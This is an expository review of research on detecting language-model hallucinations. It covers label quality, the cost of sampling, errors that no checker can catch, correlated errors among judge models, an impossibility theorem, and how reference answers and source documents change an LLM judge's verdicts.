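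*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how much such labels can inflate a detector's score. One simple detector uses perplexity, which measures how improbable an answer's words were under the model's own predictions. On Mistral 7B's answers to NQ-Open, its area under the ROC curve was 0.852 with ROUGE labels and 0.584 with labels from GPT-4o mini. That is a drop of 31%, though the paper reports 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower score. Semantic entropy's scores changed less. Averaged over three test sets, they fell from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral and rose from 0.751 to 0.760 for Llama 3.1 8B.

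Much of the inflation came from answer length. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the ROUGE threshold whether or not they were true, so a detector that responded to length appeared to find errors. Repeating the sentences of Mistral's answers added no information but raised the measured performance on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964.

Wrong answers tended to be longer, even when GPT-4o mini labelled them. In tests that gave the models five example answers first, the average length of repeated answers scored 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral. Semantic entropy, which compares the answers' meanings, scored 0.773 and 0.732, only about 0.02 to 0.05 higher.

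Three people also labelled 200 of the answers. GPT-4o mini's agreement with them was 0.723, while ROUGE's was 0.142. The sample deliberately included cases on which the two methods disagreed, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary answers. On their own sample of 500, Urlana and colleagues found that exact matching with the reference agreed with human labels 69.4% of the time, while three language models agreed between 89% and 90% of the time.

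Replacing word overlap with a judge doesn't guarantee good labels. Valjakka and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 as a judge on 300 of Mistral 7B's answers. When prompted to apply the faithfulness rule, it missed no hallucinations but wrongly flagged 144 answers, and its kappa with the human labels was 0.02. With a prompt about factual correctness, kappa was 0.62. The study also supports part of the criticism of ROUGE, because the best ROUGE thresholds on its data were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the usual 0.3, and even then kappa was below 0.5.

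They point out that Farquhar and colleagues didn't use word overlap to grade their sentence-length answers. GPT-4 judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference. So the criticism of ROUGE doesn't apply directly to the average of 0.790, although GPT-4 may have marked down some correct answers for containing more detail than the reference.

### What the extra answers cost

A judge can give a verdict after reading an answer once, but sampling requires generating further answers and comparing them. Ten answers make 45 pairs, or 90 comparisons if the checker tests every pair for entailment in both directions. If SelfCheckGPT prompts a model to check each of 20 sentences against each of 10 further answers, it needs 200 prompts.

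Mündler and colleagues found that ChatGPT used 259 tokens on average to write a description, and that detecting contradictions took 79 times as many. At 2023 prices, that came to about four US cents per description. Each prompt repeats the text before the sentence being checked, so the number of tokens grows with the square of the text's length. A report ten times as long would need about a hundred times as many.

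Fewer samples may be enough. HalluCounter performed about as well with three answers as with ten. Cherif proposes using an entailment model for the 40% of questions that look least risky and collecting five answers only for the rest. This reduces the average number of language model runs from five to three. The estimated area under the ROC curve is at most 0.634, compared with 0.688 for using self-evaluation on every question. The bakery's owner could save more runs by checking only the claims in the leaflet that would inconvenience a customer if they were wrong, such as the opening hours.

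If a model's provider reveals the probability of each word, a checker can use these probabilities with almost no extra computation. In Bouchard and Chauhan's tests on Gemini, the best F1 score from this method was close to the best score from sampling on most of the six test sets. It was higher than the best judge's score on all six, by a wide margin on the two arithmetic sets and by 0.04 to 0.08 on the others.

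Sampling also requires access to the model that wrote the text, preferably with the original prompt and settings. If the owner receives a finished leaflet from an agency that won't name its model, the checker can look only for contradictions within the leaflet.

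## Which errors can none of these checks find?

The leaflet's bread prize does not conflict with general knowledge, the owner's message or the rest of the leaflet. A more capable judge would still miss the error because it would lack the information needed to find it.

### Two bakeries, one leaflet

Two bakery owners in Bergen could send a model the same message and receive the same leaflet, which says the bakery won a bread prize in 2022. Only one of the bakeries won it. A checker with only the message and the leaflet has no basis for treating the two cases differently, so it will either wrongly flag the winner's prize or miss the error in the other bakery's leaflet.

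Flagging at random doesn't help. If the checker flags the prize with probability q, then over many such pairs of bakeries it flags a share q of the false claims and leaves alone a share 1 − q of the true ones. Its balanced accuracy is therefore (q + 1 − q)/2, which is 0.5 for any q. This argument doesn't depend on how the checker works, so it applies equally to a person, a language model and a logic solver.

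A checker can still be right most of the time by using the rarity of such prizes. If only one in 50 of the bakeries with this claim in their leaflets had won, flagging the prize every time would be right in 98% of cases. But the checker would also flag every real winner, so its balanced accuracy would still be 0.5. Flagging every prize may be sensible for a leaflet, since the owner can confirm a prize in seconds. The checker should label the claim "unverifiable", because it hasn't shown that the claim is false.

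Running the model again helps only a little. If the model has never read about either bakery, its further leaflets depend only on the message, which is the same for both. Ten leaflets with ten different prizes would show that the model was guessing, and most guesses of this kind are false. But the leaflets for the bakery that did win would vary just as much, so the variation can't distinguish it from the other.

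To tell the bakeries apart, the checker needs evidence that differs between them, such as the prize's records or a statement from the owner. A judge's training text could also provide this evidence if it included a newspaper report about the winner.

### What these claims have in common

A check could catch the prize claim if it were slightly different. A Nobel Prize for bread would contradict general knowledge, and a prize won before 2019 would contradict the owner's message. If the leaflet also said that the bakery had never entered a competition, it would contradict itself. The original claim passes every check because it is plausible, outside common knowledge, and consistent with both the message and the rest of the leaflet. It is also more harmful than a vague remark that the bakery is popular, because it is specific. Tourists may rely on it, and the real winner may object.

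Which claims belong to this class depends on what the checker knows. For some judges, it also includes the funicular's opening date.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a typical example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title, university and year (2002, 2005 and 2007), and all three titles and years were wrong. Each answer looks believable by itself, and comparing them shows only that at least two of the titles are wrong, not that all three are.

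### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues trace many such errors to facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

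In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. According to Kalai and colleagues, its hallucination rate after this stage on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, should be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the text. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This is based on the Good–Turing estimate, which uses the share of a sample that occurs exactly once to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. If many birthdays appear once, many others probably don't appear at all. A judge trained on much the same text probably lacks these facts too.

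Behind this result is a more general link between writing true statements and recognising them. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half of the statements are true, drawn from the training text, and the other half are false, picked at random. The model acts as the classifier. It accepts a statement if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. They prove that

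writing error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of possible true statements. The last term, δ, compares the total probability of the accepted statements under the model with their total probability in the training text. The difference between the two is usually small after the first stage of training.

The model can misclassify statements in two ways, and both lead it to write falsehoods. If it accepts a false statement, it also writes that statement too often. If it rejects a true one, it has given that statement too little probability, and the missing probability must go to other statements, most of which are false.

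Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is true and 364 are false, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls just below it, and the model rejects them all. The true date makes up half of the test, so rejecting it gives a classification error of 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The formula gives a minimum writing error of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

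The formula also implies that a model that rarely writes falsehoods must do well on this test. But the model could be much worse at checking real output. The test's false statements are random, like the invented basketball scores, and a model may find those easier to reject than falsehoods it wrote itself.

The formula doesn't make hallucination unavoidable, since a model that always answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in a later *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), that tests scored only on accuracy also encourage guessing.

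### Errors that a model repeats with confidence

Comparing repeated answers can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors on questions that the model could answer correctly.

Researchers tested Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on two public sets of factual questions. They selected the questions that a model consistently answered correctly over six attempts, five of them with some randomness, then asked those questions again after a short introduction. In one version, the user sounds like a child who needs help with a school project. In the other, a student called Bob is taking a hard test on which guessing is better than leaving a blank, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes. This time, the models got some of the questions wrong.

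The researchers measured how certain a model was of each wrong answer in three ways: the probability of its first word, the gap between that probability and the next most likely word's, and semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain.

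Mistral assigned high probabilities to more of its wrong answers after it was trained to follow instructions. On one set of questions, about 20% of the basic version's wrong answers had a first-word probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-trained version's wrong answers had a first-word probability of at least 0.9. Filters that suppress uncertain answers let many of these errors through, and the filter based on sampling performed worst.

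Simhi and colleagues also checked whether the confident errors were due to chance. For each model, they took the questions that produced a confident error with at least one of the two introductions and calculated the share that did so with both. That share ranged from 7% to 36%, compared with 2% to 13% for random selections of wrong answers.

The experiment also suggests that a checker could catch these errors by removing the introduction and asking again, since the models answered the plain questions correctly. Repeating the full request would be much less useful. But Simhi and colleagues excluded questions on which the model had firmly learned a wrong answer. Those errors are harder to find, because the model may repeat them however the checker phrases the question. The study doesn't show how common they are, and its models date from 2024.

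### Using other models' answers as a reference

A different model may answer correctly, or at least make a different mistake. *Measuring and Reducing LLM Hallucination without Gold-Standard Answers* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces the reference answer with answers from several other models. Its method, FEWL (Factualness Evaluations via Weighting LLMs), scores an answer by its similarity in meaning to those answers, and gives more weight to models that seem more reliable on the subject.

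To estimate the weights, FEWL generates deliberately wrong answers to the question and a correction of each. For a question about what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the wrong answer might be that they are poisonous, and the correction that they won't poison you. For each of the other models, FEWL then calculates

r = similarity to the closest correction − similarity to the closest wrong answer

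and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. A model's weight is e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all the models. If one model has r = 0.5 and another has r = −0.1, their weights are 0.65 and 0.35.

FEWL also subtracts a "laziness penalty" for an answer that resembles what the other models say about neighbouring questions. The primary colours in traditional painting are red, yellow and blue, and those of a digital screen are red, green and blue. A model that knows little about colour may give the screen colours for both. If the answer being tested is "red, green and blue" for painting, it matches the answers to the screen question, so its score drops. The full score is the average over the other models of

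½ tanh(weight × similarity) − ½ tanh(penalty)

where the function tanh limits the effect of large values. Checking 1,000 answers in this way cost less than $0.30.

Wei and colleagues prove that, on average, FEWL scores the best model at least as high as any other. By "best" they mean the model that would score highest if the comparison used correct answers. The proof requires three assumptions:

- Each of the other models has the same expertise on every question. The method itself estimates expertise separately for each question, because models' proficiency varies.
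- All the models choose from the same set of possible answers.
- For someone who already has the best model's answer, another model's answer provides no further clue to what the tested model will say. Statisticians call this conditional independence.

Shared misconceptions violate the third assumption. Suppose the best answer is that cracking your knuckles doesn't cause arthritis, but two models learned the myth that it does from the same web pages. If one model repeats the myth, the other is more likely to repeat it too, and FEWL would then give the second model credit for agreeing with the first. Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee is about ranking models over many questions, so it doesn't show that any single answer is correct.

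### How often models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used existing results from two large collections of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% | 42% |
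| Expected if models chose wrong options at random | 33% | 13% |

Random choice is a low standard, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But a plausible falsehood in a leaflet may mislead several judges in the same way. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, chose the same option on 99.9% of the Helm questions that both got wrong.

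Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers to grade the others. The judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it passed a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake. It underestimated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly.

A panel of judges has the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence entailed, contradicted or was neutral towards the other. This is also the basic step in checking an output for contradictions. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct.

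The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. A standard formula from survey research converts this into the number of independent judges that would provide as much information. For k judges with an average correlation of φ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

However many judges of this kind someone added, the number could not rise above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

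The panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. If the judges had erred independently, the majority would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. Having the judges reason before they answered made their errors more alike and lowered the effective number of independent judges to 1.9.

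Some of the pairs are ambiguous, so a few shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most of the annotators didn't choose. But ambiguity can't fully explain the shared errors, because even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the effective number of judges was only 2.7. On the pairs that all nine judges got wrong, 51% of the errors were false reports of a contradiction, although "contradiction" was the correct label for only 16.5% of all pairs.

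A check that uses two judges can let through many more errors when the judges tend to miss the same ones. If each judge misses 20% of errors and their misses are independent, 4% of errors get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.39, about 10% do.

Judges of different designs can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with Jev, a decision model that writes no explanation. One test used HealthBench, a set of chatbot replies about health that physicians had assessed against written criteria. Jev disagreed with the physicians on 92 of the criteria. On those criteria, three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) repeated Jev's mistake in 55.8% of their verdicts, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent.

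The overlap in errors was greatest where Jev was most confident. On 12 such errors, the three language models repeated the mistake in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with an expected 10. A majority vote of the three was no more accurate than Gemini alone. These criteria concern how a chatbot should behave, so the figures aren't rates of missed hallucinations. A second opinion still has some value, since the models didn't repeat Jev's mistake in 44% of their verdicts overall.

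Disagreement within a panel is therefore a good reason to have a person check a claim. In Kohli's test, the panel's majority was right on only 63.1% of the pairs the judges disagreed on. But agreement among nine judges is much weaker evidence than that of nine independent witnesses. If none of the judges has read about the bakery, their agreement is no evidence about its prize.

### Learning from true statements alone

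Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that a program usually couldn't learn to detect hallucinations, even with unlimited time and an endless supply of true statements. Their proof builds on a theory of learning that Gold introduced in 1967 and Angluin developed around 1980.

In this theory, a "language" is a set of statements. Each candidate language contains every statement true in one possible world, and one candidate is the actual language. A learner sees true statements one at a time, in any order and possibly with repetitions, and every true statement eventually appears. After each statement, the learner guesses which language is actual. It identifies the language "in the limit" if its guesses are correct from some point on, even though it can never confirm that it has reached that point.

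A hallucination detector receives the same examples. It can also check whether a candidate language contains a given statement and whether the model under test would produce it. After each example, the detector must decide whether the model can produce any false statement. It succeeds if its verdicts are correct from some point on. Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can succeed for a collection of languages if and only if a learner can identify those languages in the limit. Angluin had already shown that very few collections can be identified this way.

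An imaginary hotel with rooms numbered from 1 illustrates the problem. Statement n is "the hotel has a room n", so if the hotel has two rooms, only statements 1 and 2 are true. The candidate languages are therefore {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, each contained in the next, plus one for an endless hotel in which every statement is true. The model under test outputs every statement, so it hallucinates about every hotel except the endless one.

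An opponent who chooses the order of the examples can defeat any detector:

1. The opponent repeats statement 1. The hotel may have only one room, so the detector must eventually answer "hallucinates".
2. As soon as it does, the opponent switches to statement 2 and repeats that. The hotel may have two rooms, so the detector must again answer "hallucinates" at some point.
3. The opponent continues in the same way with statements 3, 4 and so on.

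If at some stage the detector never answers "hallucinates", the opponent stays at that statement, and the detector fails for a hotel with that number of rooms. If the detector always gives that answer eventually, the opponent works through every room number. The examples then fit the endless hotel. The model is right about that hotel, but the detector has answered "hallucinates" infinitely often.

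Karbasi and colleagues use a different illustration, in which the candidate languages are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on. Detection is possible there, contrary to what they say, because the greatest common divisor of the examples eventually equals the right number. This mistake doesn't affect the theorem.

The proof that detection is as hard as identification has two parts. The first shows how to build a detector from a learner that can identify the actual language. The detector takes the learner's current guess and searches through all possible statements for one that the model produces but the guessed language doesn't contain. Once the guess is correct, the search will eventually find a false statement if the model produces one.

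For the second part, suppose a learner has a working detector. The learner can rule out any candidate that lacks a true statement when that statement appears. A candidate that contains all the true statements and some false ones never conflicts with an example, as with the endless hotel, but the learner can give it to the detector as if it were a model's output, and the detector will eventually report a hallucination. The learner always guesses the first candidate on its list that has passed both tests so far, and this guess eventually settles on the actual language.

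Labelled false statements change this result. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible for every collection whose languages can be put in a numbered list, provided every possible statement eventually appears with a correct label, "true" or "false". The detector only has to check whether the model produces any statement labelled "false". If a hotel has 40 rooms and the model produces the statement "the hotel has a room 41", that statement eventually appears with the label "false" and the detector finds the error.

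The researchers see this as support for training with human feedback, in which people mark some answers as wrong. In the proof, however, the detector succeeds by waiting until someone labels a falsehood that the model produces, which is close to having a reference answer for every possible statement. It is still unknown how many labels a practical detector would need.

### What the theorem doesn't rule out

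In the theorem, the detector gives one verdict on everything the model could ever produce, and even one false statement among infinitely many true ones counts as hallucination. A detector can fail this strict test and still judge most individual claims correctly. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the similar point that signals inside a model can still predict errors on average.

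Other simplifications make the task easier than it is in practice. The examples contain no errors, every statement is clearly true or false, and the detector has unlimited computing power. Karbasi and colleagues argue that an impossibility result under such favourable conditions suggests that real detection is even harder. Their argument is reasonable for a detector that must never be wrong in the long run, but it gives no estimate of how often a practical detector would fail.

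A less strict standard might well change the answer. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) studies programs that must produce new true statements after seeing examples. A program allowed to make errors at a rate that shrinks towards zero can cover more of the actual language when the examples are sparse enough. Karbasi and colleagues suggest a similar relaxation for detectors, which would only have to report whether hallucinations exceed a given share of the output.

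Real judges also learn from corrections and fact-checks, not only from true statements, so their training text identifies some claims as false. This helps them detect a widespread myth, but not a false claim about a bakery prize that nobody has written about.

*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects that related proofs, which conclude that every model must hallucinate, depend on an infinite set of cases. The hotel example depends on one too. If no hotel could have more than 500 rooms, a detector could assume that the highest room number it had seen was the last, and it would eventually be right. But after seeing rooms 1 to 40, it still couldn't tell whether there was a room 41. The bakery prize example has the same difficulty with one claim and two possible worlds.

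## How much does a reference change the verdict?

Researchers can measure how much outside material, such as the records of the bread prize, helps a judge. They have one judge assess the same outputs several times, changing only what else it can read.

That material may be a reference answer, such as an approved leaflet, or a source document, such as the local history. Both can change a judge's verdicts a great deal, but not always in the same direction.

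Researchers have given model judges references almost from the start. The 2023 paper that introduced the MT-Bench test set included "reference-guided" grading, in which the judge receives a solution along with the answer it has to grade. Later studies mostly compared judges with one another or looked for biases, such as a preference for long answers. Krumdick and colleagues' work on financial questions was an exception, but it varied only the reference.

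### The same judge with and without the source

Kumar and colleagues ran the fullest set of such experiments. A judge read each output with or without the material the output was supposed to respect, while the model and the rest of the prompt stayed the same. In one case, a user had asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. A question-answering system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain the answer. The judge read this reply by itself three times and found no error. When it also had the passages, it flagged the reply, because one passage gave a price range per square foot.

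The researchers repeated the comparison on 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Without the document, Opus scored 0.587 and Gemini scored 0.575, although Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much.

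Part of this gap is because the labels record whether a claim is supported, not whether it is true, so a judge that accepts a true but unsupported claim is marked wrong. The judges' near-chance scores therefore don't show that they are bad at recognising falsehoods.

Another test used RAGTruth, a collection of answers that systems wrote from retrieved passages. People had marked the errors in these answers. The judges had to quote the faulty text, and F1 measured how well their quotations overlapped with the marked errors.

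| Judge | F1 without the passages | F1 with the passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.193 | 0.336 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.379 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.217 | 0.476 |

The strongest judge did worse without the passages than the cheapest did with them. Using a stronger judge improved results much more when the judges had the passages, although on LLM-AggreFact the three scored similarly even with the document. In answers with no marked errors, the judges flagged 73% to 80% of the text without the passages and 25% to 57% with them.

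Kumar and colleagues added a detector that had no source and looked for conflicts between an answer's own statements. False positives fell from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer, but recall also fell, from 0.648 to 0.299. Most of the marked errors contradicted the passages but nothing else in the answer.

The source helped less with some kinds of text. On dialogues, it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639, and on summaries of long documents from 0.689 to 0.700. When the judge checked translations from English, adding the original lowered recall by 7 percentage points for German and 11 for Russian. The researchers suspect that the original drew the judge's attention to differences in meaning and away from other errors. Across 49 types of error, the source generally helped most when the evidence for an error was outside the output.

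### How far to trust these figures

All three authors work at a company, Hosho. Some of their results depend on how they matched the judge's free-text complaints to the errors that people had marked. They tried two matching methods on 400 RAGTruth answers. When a small language model did the matching, giving the judge the passages raised the share of errors found from 65% to 91%. When a rule compared the quoted text, the judge found 95% of the errors without the passages and 92% with them.

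The rule gives credit for quoting a faulty sentence even if the complaint is about something else, so a judge that objects to almost everything will seem to find almost every error. The language model's matches are probably more meaningful, and a second model mostly agreed with them, but no person checked them. The drop in recall from the contradiction detector depends on the same matching, but the LLM-AggreFact scores and the F1 scores in the table don't.

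Before the experiments, the researchers also wrote down 83 testable predictions, many of them based on a theory from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms. They tested 81, of which 32 met the numerical targets and 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the quantitative predictions from the theory failed. These failures cast more doubt on the theory than on the measurements. The researchers deserve credit for listing every failure, but they kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm when they wrote them.

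### Wrong sources and partial sources

A judge may also receive the wrong source, for example when a search retrieves passages about another subject. Kumar and colleagues simulated this by giving the judge the passages for a different question.

| What the judge could read | Recall | False positives per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | 0.607 | 12.4 |
| Passages for another question | 0.761 | 20.9 |
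| The right passages | 0.923 | 7.5 |

The wrong passages raised recall only because the judge flagged more text, some of which happened to be faulty. Measuring recall alone would have made these passages look helpful. Mixing the right passages with ten irrelevant documents did less damage, reducing recall from 0.923 to 0.873.

The judge also did nearly as well with a small part of the correct source as with all of it. In a test on 166 answers, it received only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the text. Recall was 0.908, compared with 0.927 for the full source, and false positives rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. When the judge received everything except those sentences, it raised nearly three times as many false positives as with the full source, so a missing passage can lead it to flag a supported claim as a hallucination.

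On the same 166 answers, the researchers separately varied whether the judge saw the question, the source and a list of requirements. The whole gain in recall came from the source. The list, which told the judge what counted as a defect, removed the most false positives. The question had little effect on recall or false positives. The researchers chose this breakdown after their planned analysis, which also varied the type of judge, did not show the predicted pattern, so these findings need confirmation.

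### When a reference answer helps and when it harms

A reference answer has quite different effects on short answers and summaries. Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini on 500 pairs of correct and hallucinated answers from HaluEval, where each question has one right answer. They also tested it on 632 sentences from FRANK, a collection of news summaries in which people labelled the errors. The table gives balanced accuracy.

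| What the judge had for comparison | Short answers (HaluEval) | News summaries (FRANK) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.645 | 0.565 |
| The source | 0.852 | 0.769 |
| A reference | 0.919 | 0.552 |
| The source and a reference | 0.903 | 0.618 |

For short answers, the reference was more useful to the judge than the source. If a question asks when the funicular opened and the reference is "1918", the judge only has to compare two dates, whereas with a source it must first find the right sentence. Part of the advantage was automatic, because the correct answers in the test repeated the reference. The judge had little reason to flag them and did so only 4.4% of the time. Recall is a fairer comparison, and it was 0.882 with the reference and 0.850 with the source.

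On the news summaries, the judge wrongly flagged 80% of the correct sentences when given only the summary, 85% when given the summary and the reference, and 31% when given the summary and the article. It wrongly flagged 70% when given all three. Adding the reference undid 82% of the precision gained from the article.

A summary leaves out most of an article, and two good summaries may leave out different things. The article can therefore fully support a sentence that has no support in the reference. In the bakery example, if the owner's approved leaflet doesn't mention the staff, a judge that uses the leaflet as evidence may flag "nine full-time staff", although the owner's message entails that number.

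It is less clear why the reference had so much influence when the judge could also read the article. Kumar and colleagues suggest that comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long one, but they didn't test this. They repeated both reference experiments twice and got almost the same results, but they always used one judge and one collection for each kind of text. They planned the news experiment in advance but added the one on short answers later.

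### When the question makes the judge stricter

The judge that scored 0.645 on short answers saw both the question and the answer. When it saw only the answer, its balanced accuracy rose to 0.790, and the share of correct answers it wrongly flagged fell from 54% to 20%.

Kumar and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that the question led the judge to recall an answer and use it as a reference, much as Krumdick and colleagues' judges did when they wrote an answer before grading. But the two prompts in the HaluEval experiment also differed in wording, which may account for some of the change.

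The score of 0.790 is suspicious because someone who reads only "1918" can't know whether it is right without knowing the question. The judge probably picked up a difference in style between the invented answers and the correct ones, which real chatbot answers might not show. The reference improved balanced accuracy by 0.13 over this higher score, about half of the 0.27 improvement in the comparison with the question shown. On RAGTruth, adding the question changed the F1 score by no more than 0.02 for any of the three judges, so leaving out the question doesn't always help.

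### Sources that don't contain the answer

A source helps only if it contains the information that settles the claim. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) tested this in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* with 755 questions about perovskite solar cells. Many required a figure drawn from a large number of papers, such as the median efficiency of a group of devices. The researchers computed the right answers from 45,441 experimental records.

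Six systems, all using the small model Qwen3-14B, produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. Three judges graded every answer under three conditions. In the first, they had the computed answer and a rule for how close the system's answer had to be to it. In the second, they had the material that the system had retrieved. In the third, they had only the question and the system's answer.

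| Judge | What it had for comparison | Kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reference | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Nothing | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reference | 0.673 | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 0.226 | 30.1% | 40.9% |
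| Qwen3-14B | Nothing | 0.087 | 45.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reference | 0.621 | 17.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieved material | 0.248 | 25.6% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Nothing | 0.112 | 58.0% | 22.4% |

Opus's balanced accuracy was about 0.79 with or without the retrieved material. The judges received at most eight passages per question, too few to establish a median across hundreds of papers. On questions about trends and comparisons between materials, Opus's kappa was at most 0.09 without a reference and at least 0.90 with one.

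Passages helped only a little, even when a single paper contained the answer. Opus accepted 35% of the wrong answers to such questions when it had no material and 30% when it had the passages. A paper may report the efficiency of its best cell, an untreated cell and several others, so a wrong answer can be a real number from the right paper. The passage doesn't always show which cell a number belongs to.

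One of the six systems could also query the database of devices. Opus accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers when it had nothing to compare them against. When Opus could read the queries and their results, it accepted 26.0%, because it noticed mistakes such as using a mean instead of a median. With the reference, it accepted 0.8%.

These results are a best case for using a reference, because the judge received the same answer and rule that defined correctness in the study and only had to repeat a comparison that a program had already made. Even so, the two small judges got 12% and 15% of the verdicts wrong. The large difference between Opus and the small models also shows that a stronger judge can help without a reference, contrary to what the LLM-AggreFact scores might suggest.

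### Telling the judge how to use a reference

The benefit of a reference also depends on the instructions that come with it. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 11 open models choose the better of two responses and measured how often the models agreed with people. GPT-4o, a stronger model, wrote most of the references. The table gives the average agreement over five datasets for three families of prompts, two of them from earlier work.

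| Prompts | Without a reference | With a reference |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 72.3% | 74.0% |
| HREF | 72.5% | 74.8% |
| Shi and colleagues | 73.7% | 79.1% |

The earlier prompts supplied a reference with little guidance on how to use it, and gained about two points. The new prompt gained more than five. It tells the judge to check facts, especially numbers, against the reference and to penalize unnecessary additions.

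The advice about additions suits a choice between two responses, because people often prefer the more concise one. It would be risky in a hallucination check, where an addition may well be true, as the FRANK results show. Shi and colleagues measured preferences, so their gains aren't a direct measure of errors found.

Weak judges gained the most from a reference. Agreement with people rose from 61.2% to 69.6% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, but only from 85.6% to 85.9% for Llama 3.1 70B. It fell from 83.3% to 82.4% for Qwen 2.5 14B. In a smaller test, references edited by people also improved the strongest judges.

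Judges also agreed with each other more often when they had a reference. On average, two judges agreed on 81.4% of the choices with a reference and 76.6% without one. When several judges use the same reference, their agreement is weak evidence that the reference is right, because a mistake in it can mislead them all.

### When the judge ignores the reference

A judge doesn't always follow the reference it receives. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the correct references in four sets of factual questions with false ones and told the judges to grade each answer by the reference provided. For a question about the best goalkeeper, the correct reference might be Gianluigi Buffon and the false one Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, or Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer.

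The judges then graded one answer that matched the reference and one that didn't. For SciQ, a set of science questions, the table shows how often their verdicts followed the reference when the false reference was a random answer of the same type.

| Judge | True reference | False reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
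| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

A judge that rejected every answer would score 50%, and one that ignored the reference and graded by the truth would score 0%. GPT-4o scored 49.8%, close to the score for rejecting everything. The judges did worst on answers that matched the false reference, which supports this reading. Plausible replacements caused fewer errors, with GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ falling by 22 points instead of 49.

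Lee and colleagues trace the problem to what the judges had learned in training. Replacing a name with a famous person's caused more errors than replacing it with an obscure person's. Judges also followed false references more readily on questions whose answers change quickly, presumably because they had not learned a firm answer. This is reassuring for news and other recent facts, where the reference may be correct and the judge's knowledge may be out of date.

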